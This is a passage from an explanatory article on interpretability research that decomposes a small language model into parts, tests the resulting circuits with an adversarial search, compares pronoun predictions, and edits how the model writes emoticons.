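A search with the adversary kept 150 parts, including the same two pathways. The probability of "her" stayed at 44.3% under attack, so even this larger set isn't quite complete. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same problem as the set of six, because researchers selected them without an adversary. This may apply to the circuits that Chen and colleagues found, which also work with everything else switched off. Some of their variety might disappear if each circuit also had to work alongside the rest of the network.

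The researchers repeated the search for "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his", and the search kept 160 parts. Of the 150 parts for the princess, 95 appeared again at the same position in the sentence. These included the pathway for the verb, but not the one for being female. When they ran the princess sentence with only the six main parts from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts "his" by default unless information about being female overrides it. The two predictions share most of their parts and differ in a few that have a clear meaning. Comparing the parts in this way describes the relationship between two behaviours better than a single overlap score, although these sentences are far more alike than addition and science questions.

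Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to change one behaviour, how a model writes emoticons, by editing one part. They picked this behaviour because a few parts seemed to handle nothing else. They changed the writing direction of a part that the model uses for emoticons, so that emoticons would end in "o", like a surprised face. This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects on other text.

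The decomposition doesn't always withstand stronger attacks. When the adversary took 20 steps to find the most harmful combination of supposedly unneeded parts, the KL divergence between the new and original predictions was 0.83, where 0 means no difference. After 320 steps, it was 40.2. Complete robustness may not be the right goal, since an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from thousands of unused parts in a way that would never happen in practice. But nobody knows how much robustness is enough for explanations of single predictions to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

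Scale is the more immediate limit. The model is about one-fortieth the size of the smallest of the five models in Li and Subramani's main comparison, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to explain all 150 parts behind one word. They suggest that decomposing a network for only a subset of its data would take less compute. But researchers would then have to choose a task at the start again, and the parts they found might again look more specific than they are.
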